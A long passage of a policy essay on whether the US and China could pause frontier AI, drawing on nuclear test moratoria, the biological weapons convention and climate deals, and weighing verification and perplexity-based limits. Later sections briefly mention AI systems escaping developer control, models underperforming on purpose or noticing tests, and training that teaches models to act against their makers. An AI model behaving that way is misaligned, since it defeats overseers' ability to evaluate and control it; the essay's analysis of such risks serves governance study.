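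The Soviet halt put President Eisenhower under pressure. In August, his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union tested. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all rushed through more tests before the talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union set off two more in the first days of November. Eisenhower could then have called off his halt, but in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* he kept it "for the time being" and warned that he would reconsider if the Soviet tests did not soon stop. The Soviet Union stopped, and no country except France tested for almost three years.

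Lewis Strauss, who had chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (the agency that built American bombs), saw the halt in nuclear testing as a triumph for the Russians. Eisenhower replied that the commission's own policy would lead only to an endless arms race. The physicist Edward Teller argued that the Soviets could muffle underground explosions, and the Pentagon pressed constantly for new tests.

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides had agreed on how to check a nuclear test ban. About 170 monitoring posts would detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Then new American data suggested that far more small earthquakes than expected would look like tests. The data were misleading because an Air Force office had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists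 challenged the figures and some Air Force scientists doubted them, but the work was so secret that the error took years to come out.

The United States and the Soviet Union bargained over how many suspicious tremors inspectors could visit each year. American officials first wanted 20 visits, enough to sample a fifth of the unexplained tremors. They later lowered that to between eight and ten, and President Kennedy would have considered five. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three.

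A calculation shows why they cared. Suppose there are a hundred unexplained tremors a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test. Three visits give a 27% chance of catching at least one test, eight visits 58%, and twenty visits 90%. If there are only fifty unexplained tremors and ten are still tests, three visits give a 50% chance. The inflated earthquake count therefore probably made Khrushchev's offer look worse than it was.

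Khrushchev mainly objected to the inspectors themselves, whom he considered spies. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." A country that is behind has this reason to refuse inspection even if it plans to keep its word. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States and may not want Americans to count them for the same reason.

Eisenhower's formal commitment not to test nuclear weapons expired at the end of 1959. He announced in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. After that, the moratorium rested only on informal promises. A summit in Paris in May 1960 might have produced a partial test ban, but the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane two weeks beforehand.

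On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union openly resumed nuclear testing after a moratorium and carried out more than 40 tests in two months. Kennedy said in a televised address that it had been preparing in secret for many months (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). That autumn the Soviet Union raised its total of tests in an important class of large weapons from 16 to 30, while the United States had carried out 20 in that class before the moratorium. Kennedy acknowledged that the new tests alone had not given the Soviet Union superiority, but he feared the effect of another series if the United States stood still.

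President Kennedy vowed never again to offer a moratorium on nuclear tests without inspections. He also ruled out pausing tests while staying ready to resume them, arguing that the best scientists would not keep preparing an experiment that might never happen. The United States and the Soviet Union both tested heavily in 1962.

Kennedy then took smaller steps. In January 1963 he postponed underground tests in Nevada while talks were under way, but said he would not accept another indefinite halt. In a speech at American University in June, he promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each country could detect such tests from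 a distance with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It left underground tests legal because the two sides had never agreed on how to check them.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, accepted the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty on condition that underground testing continued and monitoring improved. President Kennedy agreed to these conditions to help win ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to join, and China carried out 23 atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980.

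The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty succeeded as a public health measure. A US government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The treaty achieved much less as arms control, because the superpowers kept developing new warheads through underground tests.

### Nixon gives up germ weapons

By the late 1960s, both the United States and the Soviet Union had advanced biological weapons, according to Tucker and Mahan's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009). These weapons spread living microbes to kill or disable people, animals or crops. President Nixon ordered a review of American policy in May 1969. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some ability to make the weapons, but on 25 November Nixon gave them up without asking the Soviet Union for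 anything in return. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

Biological weapons were slow to act and depended on the weather, but secret American trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out. This weakens the common explanation that the United States gave them up because they were militarily useless. American planners may have feared that poor countries would use them as a cheap answer to nuclear weapons. The weapons added little to American power because the country already had a nuclear arsenal, but they would have been worth much more to a country without one.

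Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing or possessing them. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

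Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States that year, said that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans had a hidden programme too. Nixon's move was real and generous, but Soviet scientists had no way to verify it, so it gave them no reason to stop. The United States kept to its decision even after learning how badly the Soviet Union had cheated.

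### Gorbachev stops testing and Reagan does not

In July 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. The two countries' arsenals were roughly equal, though the United States had carried out more tests.

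President Reagan's administration declined to join the moratorium on nuclear tests that the Soviet Union began in 1985. It wanted to develop new weapons and check that old ones still worked, and it doubted that it could detect small Soviet tests. It also pointed out that the Soviet Union had tested heavily just before stopping, and officials remembered that the Soviets had ended an earlier testing pause in 1961. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union observed the same limit, but it dropped the demand before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland that October.

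Gorbachev extended the Soviet halt on nuclear testing several times while the United States carried out more than twenty tests. Soviet generals grew impatient, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after almost nineteen months.

Cheating did not end the Soviet halt on nuclear testing. From July 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, worked with Soviet scientists to run earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet government had once refused to allow more than three inspections a year, and now it was letting Americans monitor from near the site. Better monitoring addressed one of Washington's objections, but Washington still wanted to keep testing.

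Gorbachev may have gained something later from his first halt to nuclear testing. In 1988 the Soviet Union and the United States each let the other measure an explosion at its own test site. He announced another halt in October 1991, and this time Congress imposed a nine-month halt on American tests the following year. By then the Cold War was over, and the United States had much less reason to want new warheads. Those halts led to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it.

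### Climate: from Kyoto to Paris

Climate negotiators also argued about who should go first. In 1995 governments agreed that rich countries would accept binding limits on greenhouse gases before poorer ones, because rich countries had caused most of the problem and could best afford to act. The United States was then the largest emitter, and China was second, with its emissions growing quickly.

In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution opposing any climate agreement that bound rich countries unless developing countries accepted new limits over the same period. The resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Supporters feared that factories and jobs would move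 abroad and that global emissions would rise anyway.

In Kyoto in December 1997, the Clinton administration agreed to cut US emissions to 7% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. It signed the Kyoto Protocol the following year but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The senators had a point about China, whose emissions roughly tripled between 1997 and 2014. But the European Union went ahead without binding targets for either country and met its own. Canada joined, missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew.

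Barack Obama and Xi Jinping tried a different approach in November 2014, when they jointly announced separate targets in Beijing after months of private talks. The United States would cut emissions by 26–28% from 2005 levels by 2025. China, which was poorer, would stop its emissions from growing by around 2030 and get a fifth of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels. Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, complained that China would have to do nothing for sixteen years. That was unfair, because China would have to build an enormous amount of clean power to reach its target, but the two countries had not promised equal sacrifices.

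The announcement weakened the excuse that each country had used for waiting, and almost every government joined the Paris Agreement a year later. Countries set their own targets under the agreement and face no penalties for missing them. Outsiders can check the results only roughly. A few weeks before the Paris conference, new Chinese statistics showed that the country had been burning up to 17% more coal a year than it had reported.

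Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate to approve it, and Donald Trump took the United States out in 2020. Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump withdrew again in January 2026. China has stayed in and kept building solar and wind power, partly because making the equipment became one of its most successful industries.

### How well does the rule hold?

The table sets each early move against the three conditions. For climate, "cost" means economic cost rather than military value.

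| Early move | Low cost to the mover? | Cheating visible? | Main rival moved too? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic offer, 1946 | No | Doubtful | No | Neither side stopped |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | No | Yes, except small underground tests | Yes | Collapsed after almost three years |
| Treaty of 1963 | Fairly low, as underground tests continued | Yes | Yes | The three original members stopped atmospheric tests |
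| US renunciation of germ weapons, 1969 | Yes | No | On paper only | The US kept to it, the Soviet Union cheated |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | No | Mostly | No | Ended after almost nineteen months |
| European cuts under Kyoto | Moderate | Mostly | No | Europe met its target |
| US and Chinese climate targets, 2014 | Moderate | Partly | Yes | The US left twice, China stayed |

Easy detection was not enough to make the nuclear testing halt last. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, its leaders did not try to hide it, and the whole world knew within days. Monitoring can expose a country that cheats in secret, but it does little to stop one that has decided to leave openly. It does let the other side respond quickly, which limits the damage. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks, though it did not resume atmospheric tests until the following spring.

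A rival's participation was not enough to keep a country in an agreement either. Both superpowers observed the 1958 nuclear testing moratorium, but it ended when Soviet leaders decided that new weapons were worth more than restraint. The United States left the Paris Agreement while China was still in it, because American voters had elected a president who opposed it.

Early commitments have lasted best when countries gave up little. Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons survived massive Soviet cheating because the United States did not need the weapons. The 1963 test ban treaty survived partly because both militaries could keep testing nuclear weapons underground. Europe is a partial exception, since it accepted moderate costs to cut emissions without the United States or China, though a recession and the earlier collapse of East German industry made its target easier to reach.

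An early move can also last without solving the problem. The world remained exposed to Soviet germ weapons after 1969, global emissions rose throughout the Kyoto years, and the 1963 treaty did not stop the arms race. This is a serious difficulty for frontier AI because, if a rogue system could do catastrophic damage from any country, a pause that one country kept while its rival cheated might leave both in danger.

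Five cases cannot prove much, especially since several influenced each other. Kennedy learned from Eisenhower's moratorium, as Reagan's officials did from the moratorium's collapse. The conditions are also easier to recognise afterwards. In 1969, for example, nobody could be sure the United States would never want germ weapons again.

### Where AI is different

The danger of nuclear weapons was obvious from the start. People had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and in 1954 fallout from an American test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Kennedy's 1963 test ban treaty therefore offered voters a benefit they could understand, cleaner air, even if they didn't trust the Soviet Union. A leader who pauses AI today has to ask voters to make sacrifices to avoid a danger that many of them have only read about.

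Governments also owned the weapons, so Eisenhower could stop American tests by giving orders to his own agencies, without shareholders losing money. A president who wants to pause AI must restrain private companies, and, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, AI already has far more economic value than atomic energy had in the 1940s. Climate is the better comparison here. The Senate voted against Kyoto's approach because of concerns about jobs, and even governments that joined had to impose costs on companies and consumers. The 2014 targets were easier to announce partly because cleaner energy was becoming a good business. Safer AI might become one too, but a company that stops training bigger models has nothing new to sell in the meantime.

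Checking a pause would probably be harder than checking the 1963 treaty. A nuclear explosion in the air leaves radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but a training run leaves no such trace. The nearest thing to Kennedy's approach is therefore a limit on large groups of chips, which inspectors can count. Even then, better algorithms could allow dangerous progress to continue outside the agreement, as underground tests did after 1963. Germ weapons are an even less encouraging comparison, because the laboratories that made them looked much like vaccine laboratories.

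AI also changes faster than diplomats work. More than five years passed between the Soviet halt of March 1958 and the treaty of August 1963, and American and Soviet negotiators met 353 times in Geneva before Kennedy's 1962 address. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a ceiling proposed at the start of five years of talks would be 243 times looser by the end.

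Restraint is easier with nuclear weapons because more bombs add little once a country can destroy its attacker even after a surprise attack. Nixon could give up germ weapons because the United States already had that protection. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which extra AI capability stops being useful, so a leader can't easily tell the generals that the country has enough.

Some differences from these earlier cases favour a pause on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their interests are less opposed. Kennedy's complaint about idle scientists also applies less, because researchers could spend a pause studying existing models, and their data centres would still be serving users. A country that paused first could therefore restart quickly if its rival took advantage. But the rival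 would know this too, and might find the pause less convincing because it would be easy to end.

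## What terms could make it worth joining before most countries do?

The terms of an agreement largely determine how much a country risks by joining early. Negotiators can delay that country's obligations until a rival accepts the same ones, keep the commitment short, or pay the country to join. Which of these they need depends on how many countries a pause must include to do any good.

### How many members are enough?

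Since the early 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett has studied why some environmental treaties succeed and others achieve little. No world government can force a country to keep a treaty, so he looks for self-enforcing treaties, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

A small example shows why treaties tend to stay small. Suppose ten similar countries can each give up 2.5 units of benefit to take a precaution that brings every country, including the one that acts, 1 unit. A country that acts alone loses 1.5. If three act together, each gains 0.5, because it gives up 2.5 and receives 3. If one of the three leaves, the other two would lose by continuing, so they stop, and the country that left gets nothing. All three therefore stay. A fourth country gets 3 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. The treaty never grows beyond three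 members, although every country would gain 7.5 if all ten took part.

Frontier AI is an easier case in one respect, because two countries do most of the development. If either left a joint pause, the other would resume, so each knows that leaving would end the pause. But while a country that leaves the treaty in the example gains nothing because the others respond at once, a country that secretly left an AI pause would get a head start before its rival noticed. A two-country pause can therefore enforce itself only if each side quickly finds out when the other restarts.

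A treaty can apply the same logic through a minimum participation clause. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least eleven countries that together used two-thirds of the world's supply had joined. It did so in January 1989, less than sixteen months after the first countries signed. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 countries, including rich ones responsible for 55% of rich countries' emissions. Once the United States refused, the others could not reach that share without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

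The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 shows how badly a clause that delays a treaty until certain countries ratify it can go wrong. The treaty cannot take effect until all 44 countries on a list of those with nuclear reactors have ratified it. India objected to being on the list and never signed, and neither did Pakistan or North Korea. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but have not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is therefore still not in force, although more than 170 countries have ratified it. It has done some good anyway, since its members built a worldwide network of sensors to detect tests, and only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2024. But members cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect.

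An AI pause should probably require only the United States and China to join before it takes effect. That gives each of them a veto, but they already have one, since a pause without either would leave a leading developer free to continue. Requiring India or Russia as well would let those governments demand concessions in return for joining. Broad membership becomes more important later, when the two leaders have stopped and other countries have time to catch up.

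### Would the work move elsewhere?

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it knew of, and China about 15%. On those figures, a pause by both would cover roughly nine-tenths of that computing power. The estimate is more than a year old and came from a sample of perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, and Gulf states have since planned very large sites. But American companies own many of the data centres abroad, so American law could apply to some of the remaining tenth.

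Those shares describe a world without a pause, and a pause would give investors and engineers a reason to move. In March 2026 Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, put five questions to people who want one, which Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reproduced:

1. What exactly would the two countries have to achieve before resuming, who would judge it, and what if only one of them thought they had achieved it?
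2. Would the United States need capital controls to stop Americans from funding chip factories, data centres and AI laboratories in third countries?
3. Would it have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers?
4. What should supporters make of the fact that autocracies commonly do both?
5. Does all this mean that every country able to host large data centres has to sign?

Investment moving to countries outside the pause is the lesser problem. An investor can move a billion dollars abroad in a day, but a frontier data centre also needs chips that a handful of firms make, mostly in Taiwan, with machines from the Netherlands and memory from South Korea. If those suppliers sold only to members, the money would buy very little computing power. The United States has also restricted American investment in Chinese chips and AI since January 2025, which is a narrow form of capital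 control.

Researchers are harder to hold back. Since October 2022 Americans have needed a licence to help advanced chip factories in China, a rule that restricts their work but not their travel. A pause could extend that rule to frontier AI anywhere. But it would not bind a foreign researcher who left an American company and went home, and many of the best researchers in the United States are foreign. China could probably keep its own researchers more easily. According to press reports in 2025, DeepSeek had collected some employees' passports. So Ball is right that a long pause would push a democracy towards measures it dislikes.

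Whether a pause can leave out the rest of the world depends on how long it lasts. Scher and colleagues expect nobody else to catch up for a couple of years, so a pause of three or six months can leave other countries out, but a ten-year pause can't.

### Can other governments move the two leaders?

None of the other large powers has committed to a pause. Hsiao reported that European governments ruled out a halt within days of Amodei's September essay. The European Union has still gone further than Washington in regulating frontier models. Its AI Act requires companies that offer models in Europe to report those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, assess and reduce those models' most serious risks, and report serious incidents. Companies that comply can still train larger models every year.

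Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, where the United States, China and India signed a statement that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. Its AI Security Institute tests both American and Chinese models. But in February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the next large summit, in Paris. British testers' experience might be useful to a joint pause, but China would have reason to be wary of them because Britain is one of the United States' closest intelligence partners.

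India has no frontier developer and mainly wants access to AI. It hosted the February 2026 summit in the same series, by then called the AI Impact Summit. Russia has joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Both countries dislike rules that others write for them. In December 2023, they were among only four countries that voted against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, which 152 supported.

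Four smaller governments have the most influence over Washington and Beijing. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could slow the supply of chips to everybody. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could each do the same through other parts of the process. They are unlikely to do so against American wishes, because all four rely on the United States for their defence. Even if they did, existing data centres would keep running, and a shortage would take a year or more to affect training.

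Any of these countries could sign first and give up nothing until the major powers join. Forty governments, for example, could ratify a pause that begins only when the United States and China have both joined. The American or Chinese leader could then tell voters that the other terms were settled and that only the rival was missing. However, a promise that requires no immediate sacrifice is weak evidence of resolve, and the Trump administration might react badly to it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

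### Terms that make an early commitment safer

**A pause could bind each country only once its rival is also bound.** Neither would have to stop until both had accepted, which removes the fear of pausing alone. In the earlier assurance game, a leader needed to believe that the rival was more than 35% likely to pause. Some American states use the same device for presidential elections, promising their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once the participating states hold a majority of electoral votes. The rule does not prevent either country from secretly restarting after the pause begins, so the start date should come after inspectors have counted chips in both countries. It also does not help with a leader who would prefer to keep racing while the rival pauses.

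A **short, renewable pause** limits what a rival can gain by cheating, as the earlier three-month example showed. When it ends, a leader can decline to renew it on suspicion alone. That makes it easier to defend at home than a pause with no end date. But it also achieves less, because researchers would solve few safety problems in three months and companies would keep their teams and chips ready to restart.

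The rule for ending or extending the pause after each period matters as much as the period's length, and it affects who decides, which is Ball's question. Under the MIRI draft, both countries must agree to loosen the limits, so either could prolong the pause indefinitely. If the pause instead lapsed unless both renewed it, either could end it. A leader who is afraid of AI will want the first rule, and one who is afraid of being stuck in the pause will want the second. They could compromise by letting the first few periods lapse automatically and having later ones continue unless one side objects.

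**Triggers agreed in advance.** Two governments that disagree about the danger today may still agree on what would change their minds. They could promise now to stop frontier development if a model passes a stated test, or if an AI system escapes its developer's control and does damage above a stated amount. A leader who thinks the warnings are exaggerated should find this promise easy to make, because he doesn't expect either event to happen. Trump has said the risk is not nearly as real as people claim, so this may be the only kind of limit that fits his views.

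A trigger could also settle how large a lead the US needs before it slows down. Amodei says that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people on a trip to Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", which means that the time to slow down never comes. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. If Congress or the president named a figure beforehand, such as nine months on an agreed index, officials could not keep raising it.

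Somebody has to notice when the event occurs, which is difficult because a company that expects to be shut down for a bad test result has a strong reason to test less, or to run its tests where no inspector can see them.

A government will join more readily if the agreement has **an exit rule** that tells it how to leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea used that rule in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A company could restart a training run much faster than a country can build a bomb, so a notice period protects the other side only if the limits still apply and the inspectors stay until it ends. A leader who follows the exit rule has not broken a promise, and so faces less backlash for leaving. Governments therefore have less to fear from signing, but their commitment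 is somewhat less convincing.

Advanced chips are the incentive the United States could most easily offer China to join. But chips sold as a reward would also help China to cheat or to race ahead afterwards. Washington could reduce that risk by selling only chips that go into declared data centres, and by releasing each batch after a clean inspection. If China broke the agreement, it would lose the next batch but keep the chips it already had, so the early batches should be small.

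**Penalties for outsiders** deal with the tenth country in Barrett's example, which enjoys the benefits of a treaty without joining. Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading the restricted chemicals with countries outside it, so a factory owner gained little by moving production to one of them. Barrett thinks this threat did much to persuade countries to join, because members had a selfish reason to carry it out. In 1990 the rich members also agreed to a fund that paid poorer ones for switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

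An AI pause could copy both halves, with chips in place of chemicals. Sanctions would put real pressure on a Gulf state or a European start-up, but almost none on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and limited pressure on China, which is learning to make its own. Penalties can therefore keep frontier development from moving elsewhere once the United States and China pause, but they can't get those two countries to agree in the first place. They would also strengthen the complaint that two powers were deciding for everyone else.

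### What inspectors can and cannot check

Several of these terms depend on each country being able to tell what the other is doing, which is partly feasible now. Large data centres show up in satellite images and in electricity use, and chipmakers know how many advanced chips they have sold and to whom. Scher and colleagues propose combining this evidence with whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors inside a declared building can count the chips.

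Telling what the chips are doing is harder, because inspectors have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, which a pause would allow. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to do this, but engineers haven't fully developed them. Until they do, their proposal would give inspectors continuing physical access, which neither Beijing nor Trump seems likely to accept.

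In early December Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for agreements that rely on tracking computing power, because developers may soon be able to build dangerous models on smaller, unmonitored clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure doesn't cover every model, so the strongest ones may have needed more.

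By the MIRI draft's figures, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy around 11,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for fourteen weeks, which is near the limit of what intelligence services could probably detect. A run a tenth as large would need about 1,100 chips and could fit in an ordinary-looking building. A stricter ceiling requires inspectors to find smaller violations, and exceeding the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only a little over a hundred chips.

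Ideas can't be counted the way chips can. If a team discovers a better training method during a pause, the discovery won't show up in a chip register, and the team can use the method on the day the pause ends.

Outside evaluators can learn more about a company's research by working inside it, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much of what they learn stays private. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, had unusually deep access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how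 to combine it.

AI companies promised to give evaluators the access that employees have, but thezvi thinks they have fallen somewhat short, mainly because they want to protect their intellectual property. If an American non-profit can't get full access from a willing American company, a Chinese inspector would have a much harder time. The details that show whether research has slowed would often help a competitor. A third party trusted by both governments could look at those details and report only whether research had slowed, but each government would then have to accept a verdict it couldn't check.

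### Choosing what to limit: the perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers limit their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on a first limit and on what they had to achieve before crossing it, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He wrote that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, which might outpace progress in monitoring. The proposal is for companies, but two governments choosing a limit would face the same difficulties.

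To find the score, a tester gives the model a text it has never seen. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester takes the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average of these logarithms with the sign reversed, and a lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%.

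A later model, at about 0.76 (47%), began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI had been giving its models. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, close to 50%. He doesn't know what they will be, which is partly why he wants a limit before then.

A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computation because it does not loosen as algorithms improve. A METR employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* made this point, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

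On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* turned the idea into two principles: AI should exceed people only within limits, which can move as safety methods improve, and no one should pass a threshold without first proving that their safeguards are adequate. Developers would first have to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing, which has become harder as models have improved. OpenAI complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow similar standards, and said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A government that paused without knowing its rival's standards would have much the same complaint.

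Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but he thinks perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

It misses half of how companies now improve models. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and write code. Perplexity measures only the first stage. Kaplan compared it with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of the finished model into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

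| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet similarly had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The blogger thezvi noticed that OpenAI's graph shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI built until late 2025.

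Kaplan also thinks the number is easy to manipulate. Companies usually cheat on benchmarks to look better than they are, but a developer who wants to appear to comply with a limit needs a worse score. Small changes to training could lower the score without making the model any weaker, so evading the rule would take almost no effort.

His third objection is that the limit could make AI more dangerous. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, and Kaplan thinks this stage carries more risk of teaching a model to act against its makers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones helped cause some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, its larger recent models also behaved somewhat better than its smaller ones. Kaplan accepts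 that this evidence is weak, because larger models are also better at noticing when they are being tested.

Pachocki had admitted some of this. He wrote that developers use different data, that perplexity does not correspond neatly to ability at particular tasks, and that reasoning step by step makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity score. Kaplan's figures show how large that last effect can be.

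Kaplan would also track the abilities of finished models, their capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside each company would check the results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) links this to Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. In late November, Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. A waiting period is attractive because anyone can count days, but an inspector would need a company's internal records to see whether its researchers had waited.

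These alternatives have weaknesses too. A company could leave a few skills untrained until after the test, and a model might perform badly on purpose. METR's report suggests that estimating the speed of AI research still depends on judgement. Kaplan says that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is strong, but a model with a high loss may be strong too. A treaty could set limits on several measures, including loss, and require a halt when any limit was crossed. A cheat would then have to evade every test, though the two governments would have more results to argue about.

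The United States and China would also have trouble comparing their models' loss. Companies measure loss on their own texts and divide those texts into tokens differently, so only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are comparable. Microsoft produced a directly comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, but only because OpenAI let it use OpenAI's test text and tokenizer. That text comes from OpenAI's internal code, which the US government would be very unlikely to let OpenAI share with a Chinese company. The two countries would need a new test set that neither side's developers had seen, and access to each other's unfinished models to run it on.

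For a first agreement, a limit on computation still looks easier to enforce than any of these, because inspectors can start by counting the chips and the hours they ran. The limit would have to be lowered regularly as algorithms improve. Tests of finished models could trigger an earlier stop.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other, through the regular Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel that the White House announced in September. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said how serious an incident must be to require a warning, or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the U.S. president's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according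 to Stan.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described a somewhat larger purpose. Before the summit, he said he wanted protocols so that both sides could agree on the leading dangers, including uncontrollable agents and attacks by groups that no state controls, as *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reported. He also said of the AI companies, "They can slow down anytime they want to." In his November speech about testing models and reporting serious incidents, he spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

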